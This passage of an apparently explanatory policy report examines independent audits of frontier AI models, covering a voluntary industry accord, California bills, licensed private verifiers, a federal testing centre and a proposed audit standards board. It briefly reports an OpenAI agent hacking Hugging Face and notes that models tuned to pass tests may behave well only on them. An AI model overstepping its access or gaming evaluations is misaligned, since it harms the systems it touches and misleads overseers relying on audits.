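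Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are complex and very hard for outsiders to "get into". That is partly true, but it is also a reason to doubt that the accord's external audits will achieve much without deep access. Innovation and safety can conflict over time and money, at least in the short term, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang said they do not conflict. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing.

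The accord can't be judged on results yet. A good early sign would be a company naming its auditor, disclosing the fee and any other business between them, and publishing the scope of the audit before the work begins.

### State laws and private verifiers

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of frontier models hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which the state passed in 2025, requires developers to disclose whether outsiders helped evaluate their models. It doesn't require them to involve any, so a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsiders took part. This disclosure rule is less demanding than the accord's promise to hire an auditor, but the state can enforce it.

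Some reformers want governments to license private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations, to check developers against publicly set goals. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have given developers certified by such bodies a defence against some lawsuits. Private bodies may be able to pay for scarce expertise and update their tests faster than a government agency.

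The Gujarat experiment suggests that if developers can choose among several licensed verifiers, each verifier has a reason to be lenient. Protection from lawsuits would make a lenient certificate very valuable. The power to revoke a licence might not be enough to prevent this, since Gujarat's regulator could already decertify auditors under the old system. Random assignment and independent re-checks would be better safeguards, though they would reduce the competition that supporters of licensed verifiers want.

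The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, puts independent verification in the same subtitle as transparency and whistleblower protection. These belong together because an employee who can safely report that the company misled its verifier provides a check that no outside test can.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine them for serious failures. They also define AI Assurance Levels, which range from limited, one-off audits to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A company could still advertise a low-level audit as proof of safety, but customers could more easily spot the exaggeration if every report stated its level.

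### The government's own testing centre

A government laboratory could avoid the problem of payment because it doesn't need clients. The United States has one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that states could use this kind of federal expertise for standardised risk tests.

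The main concern is that the centre's jobs conflict. When the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, the department asked it to test US companies' models and to help protect those companies from burdensome foreign regulation. An unfavourable test result could make the second job harder. The centre's leaders also answer to an administration that wants developers to police themselves, and the centre relies largely on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models before release. None of this proves that the centre has softened a result, but a developer's critics may find a favourable one hard to trust.

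Government testers can also overlook a problem without any political pressure. Raji and colleagues recall that NIST tested facial recognition products for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. NIST first measured these differences in 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the issue, and found that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Outside auditors are therefore useful even where a competent public laboratory exists, because they may ask questions the laboratory has not considered.

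### A board to set audit standards

The methods for auditing AI systems are still unsettled, though most of these plans assume that people know how to audit one. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators despite doubts about the state of the science. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews documents on audits of complete AI systems rather than single components. Over half don't specify who the auditor should be, and more than 66% of the audits are only concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

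Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, similar to the bodies that set accounting standards. The board would set rules for how auditors work and revise them as the technology changes. They think a fixed standard would quickly become obsolete. For example, a standard written for ChatGPT in 2022, when it handled only text, would not have covered the images it could process a year later.

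They want auditors to examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as well as the finished product. Auditors should be suspicious if a company's own monitoring has never recorded a failure, because a responsible company would have found some. Auditors may sign confidentiality agreements to gain access, but the agreements themselves should be public, so that readers know what an auditor might have had to leave out. A board could require publication for every audit, which an individual auditor would struggle to insist on with a large client.

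Manheim and colleagues also warn that a bad audit may cause harm as well as waste money. If a developer repeatedly adjusts a model until it passes a simple test, the model may learn to behave well on the test and badly elsewhere. They therefore want audits to be separate from the development process, and they insist that it must be possible to fail one. They think auditors should establish the facts, including whether a company meets a given standard, but should not decide which models are acceptable. Regulators and the public should decide what to require.

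The proposed board would need developers' technical knowledge, but developers with seats on it could weaken the rules. Manheim and colleagues recognise this danger, since they criticise the Frontier Model Forum as a way for industry to keep control of standards. They also want regulators and members of the public on the board, though these members may have less time and expertise than the developers' representatives.

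The board would also need someone to enforce its standards. The US accounting board has influence largely because the Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to follow its rules. No agency has similar power over audits of frontier models, and the companies have agreed under the accord only to work out standards among themselves.
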